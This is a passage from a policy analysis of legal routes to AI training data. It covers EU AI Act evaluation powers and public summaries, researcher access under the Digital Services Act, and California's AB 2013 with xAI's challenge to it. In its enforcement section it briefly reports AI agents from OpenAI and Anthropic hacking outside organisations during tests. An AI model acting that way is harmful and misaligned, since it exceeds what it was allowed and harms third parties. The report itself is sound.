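Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. The article neither mentions datasets nor excludes them. A provider could argue that the Commission does not need a dataset of trillions of tokens to check a form a few pages long. Narrower requests would be easier to defend. For example, the Commission could check a published list of domains by asking for the full list, with the amount of text scraped from each, to see whether the provider had published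 the 10% with the most text.

The Commission can also evaluate the model under Article 92, but only to investigate systemic risks or to assess compliance when the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Officials who doubt a public summary therefore have to request information from the provider before they can examine the model.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what this can include:

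- programming interfaces and internal access
- source code
- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it

The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more. Its decision must specify the components, the conditions and the deadline, and can set a minimum connection speed. Providers may not impose restrictions that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make them stop logging what the evaluators do. METR had much weaker terms at OpenAI. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

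Training data is not on the list. Article 92 gives the Commission access to "the general-purpose AI model", and the regulation requires providers to open the elements of that model. A dataset is not part of the finished model. The Commission could argue that the list is open-ended and that some employees can open the dataset, but an implementing regulation cannot widen the powers in the Act itself. Lawmakers also named training datasets in the rules for high-risk systems, which suggests that they left them out of Article 92 on purpose.

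The narrower reading seems stronger, so an information request is probably the safer legal way to get the data. No public case has tested either reading. Evaluators with access to the model's weights could still test whether particular collections were in the training data, but these tests could not show that the provider's list of sources was complete.

### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It normally invites applications and can keep a standing list of suitable people. It can also select experts through public procurement, or directly appoint members of the scientific panel that advises it under the Act.

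Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, and the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, the Commission would probably have to consider METR's free use of OpenAI's models, but it could still appoint METR.

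Experts must declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, commented on the March 2026 draft of the regulation in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). It supported access to weights and infrastructure because testers who can only query a model may miss serious risks, but it found the independence rules weak. The rules looked back only 12 months and overlooked research funding, free computing power and advisory roles. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency looks back three years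 for its experts' jobs in the drug industry, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering five years.

Uuk recommended barring evaluators from having ties to any provider during their appointment and from joining one for 12 months afterwards. He also proposed letting experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because few people have the necessary skills. The final regulation includes two of his suggestions, declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts, but does not restrict which jobs experts take afterwards.

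Uuk also asked for published summaries of the findings, longer evaluations, and access to versions of a model without its safety measures. The regulation requires none of these. Without a duty to publish, researchers outside the process may never learn what the experts found. None of his seven recommendations concerned training data.

### From five summaries to 39

The duty to publish summaries began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Several leading companies released new models in the meantime without using the template. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) collected what OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral had published instead for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3. Each had published a few sentences naming sources such as public web data, licensed data and user data.

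Open Future suspected that the companies were stalling. It also suggested that they might not want to reveal how similar their datasets were, since they had probably all taken whatever public data they could get. If so, the names of their main web sources are hardly trade secrets. Their methods of filtering and mixing data may be trade secrets, but the template does not require companies to publish them.

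*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) covers a January 2026 search that found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The search found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The paper grades the five documents on up to 242 points, scoring each point 0, 0.5 or 1 and giving more weight to the important ones. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether readers can obtain and understand it.

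| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, the same researchers argued that well-funded companies could surely do what small teams had done. This is a fair point about effort, but the small teams also had less to disclose. Bria used only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM3 apparently reported that the developers had done no crawling themselves, so they had no domains to list. SpeakLeash did report crawled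 data for Bielik, and its summary scored only 51.5% for usefulness in that section.

The grades are also based only on the documents, so a well-written but false summary could score highly. Microsoft's low grade does not prove a breach, because Phi-4 came out before August 2025 and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

According to the blogger Maynard, Google, Meta and OpenAI had begun using the template by mid-2026, but Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. He attributed the difference mainly to the later deadline for older models. The later deadline cannot explain the missing summary for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because that model came out in 2026.

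Many more summaries appeared around the start of enforcement. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 by 7 August. The lab graded 38 of them, mostly with a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, and thought another 20 models needed a summary. A compliance rate can't be calculated from these numbers because one summary can cover several models.

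The domain list would help publishers more than any other part of the template, but according to the lab, no provider had named the websites it crawled. The argument over whether listing 10% is enough has therefore had no practical effect yet. Most providers also named Common Crawl without giving the version, so a site owner cannot check whether the snapshots those providers used contain a particular page.

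The lab had trouble even working out which models a summary covered. Google used one summary for a family of models, though the lab saw significant differences in how the company had trained them. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not have to publish a second one if it had built Sol from Luna.

Other summaries left out specific answers. Mistral did not identify its crawlers, and site owners need that information if they want to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers could not tell whether it had used them. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images. Among Chinese developers, the lab found a summary only from MiniMax.

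IBM scored 100% for data disclosure in Wan and colleagues' index, but the AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes IBM's Granite 4.1 Vision among the models without a training-data summary. The lab's listings reflect its own reading of the law, and only the Commission can fine a provider for a missing or inadequate summary.

### Requests for information, but no proceedings

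The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as its *General FAQ* confirms. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He says the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

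Two days later, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in a Euractiv interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected their models from theft, monitored their use and worked with outside evaluators. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name them.

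These accounts describe requests for explanations and mention no request for a dataset. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not answer. This resembles the AI Office's two-step procedure for high-risk systems.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. Whistleblowers could be especially valuable because an engineer who worked on a dataset may know that the summary omits a source, which outsiders can rarely discover by testing the model.

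The most public enforcement case so far concerns the behaviour of AI agents, not training data. In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers such incidents. A Commission spokesperson said in December that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no proceedings or fine over a training data summary.

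### Fines and the deadline for older models

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

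The same maximum fine applies whether a provider publishes no summary of its training data, withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A provider therefore can't lower its maximum fine by misleading officials instead of openly refusing them, as it can under the high-risk rules.

The maximum fine may still be too low to deter a company with much to hide. Anthropic's copyright settlement cost several times the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, so such a company might prefer the fine to disclosure, as Shen and colleagues warned. However, the Commission can also require the provider to comply, or restrict or withdraw the model.

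Daily penalties would put more pressure on a provider that keeps delaying. Uuk noted that the Act and the draft regulation mentioned such penalties for general-purpose models without specifying when the Commission could impose them or how high they could be. The final regulation still does not specify either point.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

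Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they can't find some of the information, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, they may leave gaps but must state and justify them.

The later deadline can also affect newer models. If a provider builds a new model by further training an older one, the new summary only has to cover the added data and refer to the original model. The provider can leave the older model's pretraining data, which is usually far larger, undescribed until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the summary for SmolLM3 gave no details of the earlier model Hugging Face had built it on. They were unsure whether the law allowed this and did not mark the summary down.

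## Researchers' right to platform data in Europe

The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to see training data. However, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, entitles approved researchers to non-public data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applications opened on 28 October 2025, but regulators had not approved any by mid-September 2026. ChatGPT comes under the same rules in January 2027. Nobody has yet tested whether researchers could use the DSA to see the text ChatGPT's models were trained on.

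### From application to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to platform data. Under Article 40(12), they ask the platform directly for data that is already publicly accessible on its service, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Each EU country has a regulator for the DSA, called the digital services coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on access. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

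The DSA and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lay down the steps for non-public data:

1. Application. Researchers apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the platform's. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. They also describe the data they want and explain why they need it.
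2. Vetting. The platform's coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
3. Reasoned request. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal demand that sets the date and conditions of access, and publishes a summary.
4. Objections. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator has 15 days to rule.
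5. Mediation. A platform that still disagrees has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator may decline. If it accepts, mediation must begin within 20 working days of the request and end within another 40. If it fails, the coordinator's ruling stands.
6. Access. The platform transfers the data or opens it in a secure processing environment, where researchers analyse it on machines run by the platform or a third party. The operator logs their access and must provide enough computing power for the project.

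If every step took the maximum time without extensions, researchers would wait nearly eight months (145 working days plus 30 calendar days), and a lawsuit could make the wait longer.

The conditions of access are generous. Under the regulation, commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access, though they can justify stricter security. The platform must supply the documentation researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It may not restrict the use of standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request allows it.

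The regulation has no procedure for checking that the data a platform provides is complete. A coordinator can examine a platform's claim that certain data does not exist, but researchers have to notice for themselves if the platform silently omits records.

Irish law obliges platforms to give researchers access to data once the regulator has issued a reasoned request, according to the Law Reform Commission's updated text of the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). Researchers cannot fine a platform that refuses, but the European Commission, which has final responsibility for enforcement, can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover under the DSA.

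### Ten months without an approval

Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and their request included TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The Irish regulator refused the request on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the application failed five of the seven criteria, although two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

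The Irish regulator found that the three applicants had not proved they were eligible researchers. They all worked at Dutch universities, but their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had applied through the Dutch coordinator and expected Dutch law to govern the case, but the decision fell under Irish law and the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The regulator also found that they had not sufficiently justified the data and periods they requested, or shown that they could keep the data secure.

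Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame, since they applied before most of the official guidance came out. They prepared their application like a bid for research funding. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start, though small research groups rarely have such help.

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main subjects. On 16 September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that coordinators still had not approved any applications for non-public data (Bruns's notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services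 Act*, 2026).

Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold to help researchers describe what they need, but Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. Applicants may request data that isn't listed, though they then have to guess what exists and still justify why they need it.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, made one of the first requests. It asked for Google data on how many people still visit websites after a search instead of stopping at Google's AI-written summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch is already using its vetted access. But AlgorithmWatch's own account mentions only a request, and Weller's statement, made 12 days after their article, suggests that the non-profit was still waiting.

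### The fine on X

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more firmly. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate archive of advertisements.

X had charged for access and turned researchers away. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that the Commission considered such charges unlawful, particularly where researchers have no dedicated alternative. Platforms also may not reject researchers solely because they live outside the EU or, for public data, solely because they lack an institution. For non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation.

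On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to remedy the breaches, as Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports. The plan includes better access for researchers, according to a brief summary in Zazoom's *L'Ue accetta il piano di X dopo la multa da 120 milioni* (2026).

X is also challenging the fine in court. In September, the United States asked to intervene on X's side, and the EU responded that it was ready to defend the decision (BNN Bloomberg, *EU says 'ready to defend' X fine*, 2026). If X wins on researcher access, the Commission will lose its main precedent for punishing platforms that obstruct researchers.

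### How far the right reaches into training data

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this gap by reading the word narrowly, to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. The European Commission's examples in the regulation's preamble are much broader. They include records of what individual users saw and how they reacted, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of tests on new features.

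A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show, typically learns from those histories. Researchers can therefore ask for much of a recommender's training data, even though the list does not use that term. The list also includes archives of moderated content, which platforms can use to train software that detects posts breaking their rules.

The list contains no data like the web pages and books used to train a large language model, but its entries are only "current examples" and, according to the list, the relevant data may change. Whether researchers can request such text became a practical question on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra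 duties that come with designation. Researchers cannot use Article 40 to get data about chatbots that the Commission has not designated, such as Anthropic's Claude.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether it also covers the ordinary chat function. They argue that chat may be a "related system", in which case OpenAI must assess its risks together with those of search. Even if it is not, they think the assessment should cover how the model was designed, "from training data to output ranking", because these choices affect the information millions of people receive.

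Their argument concerns OpenAI's own risk assessment, but it also helps researchers, because Article 40(4) lets them request data to study the same systemic risks. The research must concern risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children.

Suppose a linguist suspects that OpenAI's filters remove too much text in minority languages, as C4's word list did with African American English. She could present this as a risk of discrimination or a risk to media diversity. Because access has to be proportionate, she would have a better chance if she requested removal rates by language and random samples from before and after filtering, rather than the whole dataset. If OpenAI objected that the samples reveal trade secrets, the coordinator could require her to read them in a secure environment. But if OpenAI had deleted the rejected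 text, it could truthfully answer that it no longer had it. A company whose search engine runs on another company's model might likewise answer that it doesn't have any of the training data.

Other audits would probably fall outside the right. An auditor checking for test questions in the training data would struggle to present them as a systemic risk to the EU. A novelist looking for her own book would usually lack the required affiliation, and even with access she could not use the data for a lawsuit. Vetted researchers may use the data only for their approved research, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

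### The auditors whom platforms hire

Article 37 of the DSA requires designated services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess systemic risks. They are entitled to all relevant data, access to the company's premises, and answers to their questions. Article 37 makes no exception for training data, so an auditor could ask for ChatGPT's training data if it were relevant to OpenAI's risk assessment.

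| | Vetted researcher | Researcher using public data | Hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves or chooses them | National coordinator | The platform, under criteria in the DSA | The platform |
| What they can see | Non-public data needed to study a systemic risk | Data publicly accessible on the service | All data relevant to the audit, and the premises |
| Who sets the question | The researcher, within the list of systemic risks | The researcher, within the same list | The DSA |
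| What the public learns | Results, free of charge | Whatever the researcher publishes | A report, with confidential parts removed |

Auditors have much wider access than researchers, but less freedom to follow up an unexpected finding. The DSA bars a firm from auditing a company if it has recently sold that company other services related to the matters being audited, and limits how long one firm can audit the same company. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as providers of high-risk AI systems do with their certifiers.

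Outsiders also struggle to use the published reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the risk assessments and audits as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Scott and Jahangir's outlet built an AI search tool to help readers. The reports can still guide researchers' applications, because platforms must update their data catalogues to reflect what the audits cover.

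### Adapting the right to AI developers

A version of Article 40 for AI developers could keep much of the procedure. A public authority would choose the researchers, so access would not depend on the developer's goodwill. Trade secrets would affect how researchers see the data but would not automatically block access. Secure environments would suit training datasets particularly well, because a developer could keep trillions of tokens on its own machines and let researchers search them there.

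The proposal would need a different test of which companies it covers. A threshold of 45 million users misses developers that sell powerful models mainly to businesses, so lawmakers might instead use a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it. Lawmakers would also have to name training datasets, filtering code and samples of removed text, or developers could exploit the vagueness of the word "data", as platforms do. The proposal would need to allow access for checking developers' claims about safety and test scores, and require developers to keep the relevant records.

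Critics can cite the first ten months of Article 40 to argue that vetting each project separately is too slow. If an authority takes months to vet a project, the developer may have replaced the model by the time it finishes. Vetting researchers once and then letting them run approved kinds of search on each new dataset would be faster, but regulators would have less control over individual projects.

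Privacy is a more serious objection. Platforms also raised it against Article 40, claiming that researchers would be careless with sensitive data. Weller noted that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That reply is weaker against an AI developer that does not share its dataset, so the case for access would depend more on how well the secure environment protects the data.

The rule against commercial interests could also exclude people with the most relevant experience. A strict coordinator might reject METR, for example, because it uses OpenAI's models for free. A looser rule would allow such conflicts of interest.

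Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that other scientists may be unable to check findings based on data that only the approved team can see. An AI version of this right could reduce the problem by requiring developers to preserve the exact dataset and the researchers' code, so that a second vetted team could repeat the analysis.

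## California's disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Like the EU's public summary requirement, it gives nobody a right to see the data itself. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it would destroy the company's trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and an appeal court heard the case in November. The appeal court's ruling could also affect stronger laws, because developers can raise the same arguments against an audit or an inspection.

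### Who has to publish, and what

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or significantly changes a generative AI system that the public in California can use. This includes individuals and government agencies as well as companies, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Generative AI here means software that produces text, images or other content imitating its training data, so the law does not cover a tool that only ranks job applicants. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) notes that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download.

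The law covers free and paid systems released since 1 January 2022. Developers must publish a summary before each release, and again before any update that materially changes what the system does or how well it works. According to the law firm Proskauer, the summary must cover more than pretraining data, because the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, testing and validation.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can count as a developer too. But Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* refers to data "used by the developer", so such a company could argue that it only has to describe the data it added.

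The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies. For all other systems, the summary must address at least twelve topics. Outsiders can test some of the answers, but mostly only to show that one is false.

| Topic | What an outsider might check | What stays hidden |
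|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Known faults of any dataset the developer names | Sources it omits or describes only by category |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Very little | Why the developer rejected other data |
| Number of data points, which can be a range | Whether the figure is plausible | The exact size |
| Types of data points | Whether they fit the system's abilities | The share of each type |
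| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | A "no", if the model reproduces a protected work | Which works the developer used |
| Purchase or licensing | Public announcements of deals | The terms of the contracts |
| Personal information | A "no", if the model reveals private details | Whose information it is |
| Aggregate consumer information | Very little | Which consumers it describes |
| Cleaning or other modification, and its purpose | Very little | Rules, thresholds and removal rates |
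| Collection period | Whether the model knows of later events | When the developer collected a given page |
| Dates of first use | Very little | Which model used which version of the data |
| Use of synthetic data | Very little | The generating model and the amounts |

Under the law, C4's developers could probably have described their data cleaning in one sentence about removing offensive pages, without revealing the word list or its effect on African American English. The law also doesn't define "data point". C4 has 365 million data points if its developers count documents, and more than 400 times as many if they count tokens.

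Supporters of the law stress how little it requires. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a non-profit, told the appeal court that developers do not have to hand over datasets, source code or proprietary algorithms. The law also does not require them to answer questions, run searches or let anyone sample the data.

### No penalty of its own

AB 2013 sets no fine for a missing or false summary. Popular AI reports that a state Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business practices. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the disclosures. But *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) noted in January that the Attorney General had neither begun enforcement nor issued guidance on how detailed a summary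 must be.

The law also doesn't assign any official to compare summaries with the data. If the Attorney General sued a developer, the state could use discovery to demand the underlying records, and a judge could decide who saw them. Such a lawsuit might be a better test of a summary's completeness than anything in AB 2013.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI's disclosure covers all its systems together, in categories broad enough to fit almost any large language model. It dates the start of data collection to around 2018. According to Popular AI, xAI's disclosure lists similarly broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj found Anthropic's disclosure general too, though less so than OpenAI's.

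An auditor can learn from OpenAI's document that the company used synthetic data and its users' information. The starting date is less useful because it doesn't rule out older material, such as a photograph posted in 2015 that was still online in 2018. Because OpenAI describes its systems together, an auditor also cannot tell which sources went into a particular model.

OpenAI and xAI describe their data sources so similarly that nobody could use the descriptions to tell the two companies' datasets apart. This is a problem for California, whose legislature wanted people to make informed choices between AI systems. It is also a problem for xAI because, as Sokhansanj argues, if the Attorney General accepts disclosures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable.

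### xAI's three claims

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It published its own disclosure the next day. In January it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law until the case was over. The request, xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), relies on three constitutional claims.

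The first concerns property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and xAI applies this to its data in four steps:

1. The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets.
2. Trade secrets are property, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data.
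3. The essence of this property is the owner's right to keep others out, which publication ends for good.
4. California offers no compensation.

As a fallback, xAI relies on a looser test, under which courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic loss and the nature of the government's action. The company began acquiring data in spring 2023, before lawmakers introduced the bill in January 2024, and says it had every reason to expect secrecy.

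xAI's second claim is that California is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. xAI argues that the exemptions favour some purposes over others, and that lawmakers wanted to influence what models say by exposing "biased" data. It also says consumers care about how a model performs, which xAI's published test results show, and have no use for a list of datasets. According to PPC Land, xAI asked in the complaint how a consumer could know whether a navigation model trained on 1,000 road maps is better than one trained on 10,000.

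Third, xAI claims the law is too vague to follow. It says it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" means 100 words or 100 pages. In its complaint, the company also asks whether a developer may name "the Internet" as a source or must list court websites and the Library of Congress.

California replied that the law does not require anyone to disclose trade secrets, that the information it does require is factual and commercial, and that it gives enough guidance. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the filing.

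### Why the judge refused

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request on 4 March 2026. PPC Land (2026) gives a detailed account of his order.

xAI won one preliminary point. California had argued that the company faced no real threat and so could not sue. Bernal disagreed, because xAI clearly did not want to disclose more and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

xAI lost on trade secrets because it had described the industry instead of its own data. It had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". But he accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them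 could be trade secrets", as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic report in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Its outcome depended largely on which of three tests the court applied:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
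- Under the most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, the state can generally require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial, unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome.

Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public rather than report to the government. Under a 2025 appeals ruling in a case brought by drug makers, such laws generally face strict scrutiny unless they regulate commercial speech. He thought AB 2013 probably did, because it informs people deciding whether to use a product, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. He also rejected xAI's theory about bias, because the phrase xAI relied on came from a trade union federation's advocacy, not from the statute or any legislator.

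However, the judge had too little evidence to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but an injunction requires that it be likely to win.

Bernal responded to the vagueness argument by noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" in its own complaint without difficulty, and that a list of topics can give fair warning without being exhaustive. He left open whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from others, since xAI had not claimed to operate any.

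The law firm Jones Walker (2026) emphasises that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, which leaves open whether AB 2013 is constitutional. At trial, xAI could present evidence about specific datasets, and California would have to justify the level of detail it demands. Bernal later paused the case to await the appeal, so neither side is gathering that evidence for trial now, but the duty to publish remains in force.

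### The appeal

xAI appealed in March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states. Its opening brief called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In a later brief, it argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered in July that the summaries help people compare systems and understand where biases or limitations may come from, and that xAI had still not identified a secret it would have to publish.

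Several outside groups filed briefs supporting the state. LASST, joined by 28 scholars and organisations, compared the summary to an ingredient label. One of its examples was parents who want to know whether a chatbot was trained on data known to contain child abuse images, for which it cited Thiel's audit of LAION-5B. A summary that gives only broad categories, as OpenAI's does, would not help those parents because it doesn't name the datasets.

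The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises another brief, submitted by the institute itself, which is based at Columbia University. Although the institute is devoted to the First Amendment, it took the state's side, arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, joined AI researchers in telling the court that secret training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and test questions (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). CAIDP's page on the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), adds that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against AI helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether developers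 have removed it. This is a good argument for inspecting filters but a weak one for AB 2013, because a developer could truthfully say that it removed dangerous material even if it missed most of it.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The law is weak on this point because its twelve topics are only a minimum. The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November.

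### When training data is a trade secret

Under California and federal law, a trade secret must be valuable because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that goes to court must also describe the secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

xAI probably meets the requirement to protect its information. It says its staff sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need, and that its systems alert security when someone moves certain data. Whether the information is valuable because it is secret depends on how much detail the state demands.

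A list of sources can in principle be a trade secret, even if every source on it is public. xAI gives the example of legal text, where most developers think of the courts' own websites, but one that also finds a less obvious collection may train a better model. A rival that learned of the collection could copy it without having to search for it. Courts have also protected new combinations of public information. But a developer that discloses only that it used "public internet data" reveals nothing of this kind, and one that names Common Crawl reveals very little, because so many developers are known to use it. xAI has since published a summary of Grok's training data under EU law, so the information in that summary is no longer secret.

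A filtering recipe is a stronger candidate for a trade secret. The exact thresholds, classifiers and mixing weights may have taken months of costly experiments to find, and a competitor could apply them to its own data. A company would still have to show that its recipe differs from published ones, such as the Allen Institute's for Olmo 3. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether they cleaned the data and why, but it does not clearly require them to disclose the recipe. xAI itself argued that the question about cleaning would put its secrets at risk only if the law demands more than a "yes" or "no".

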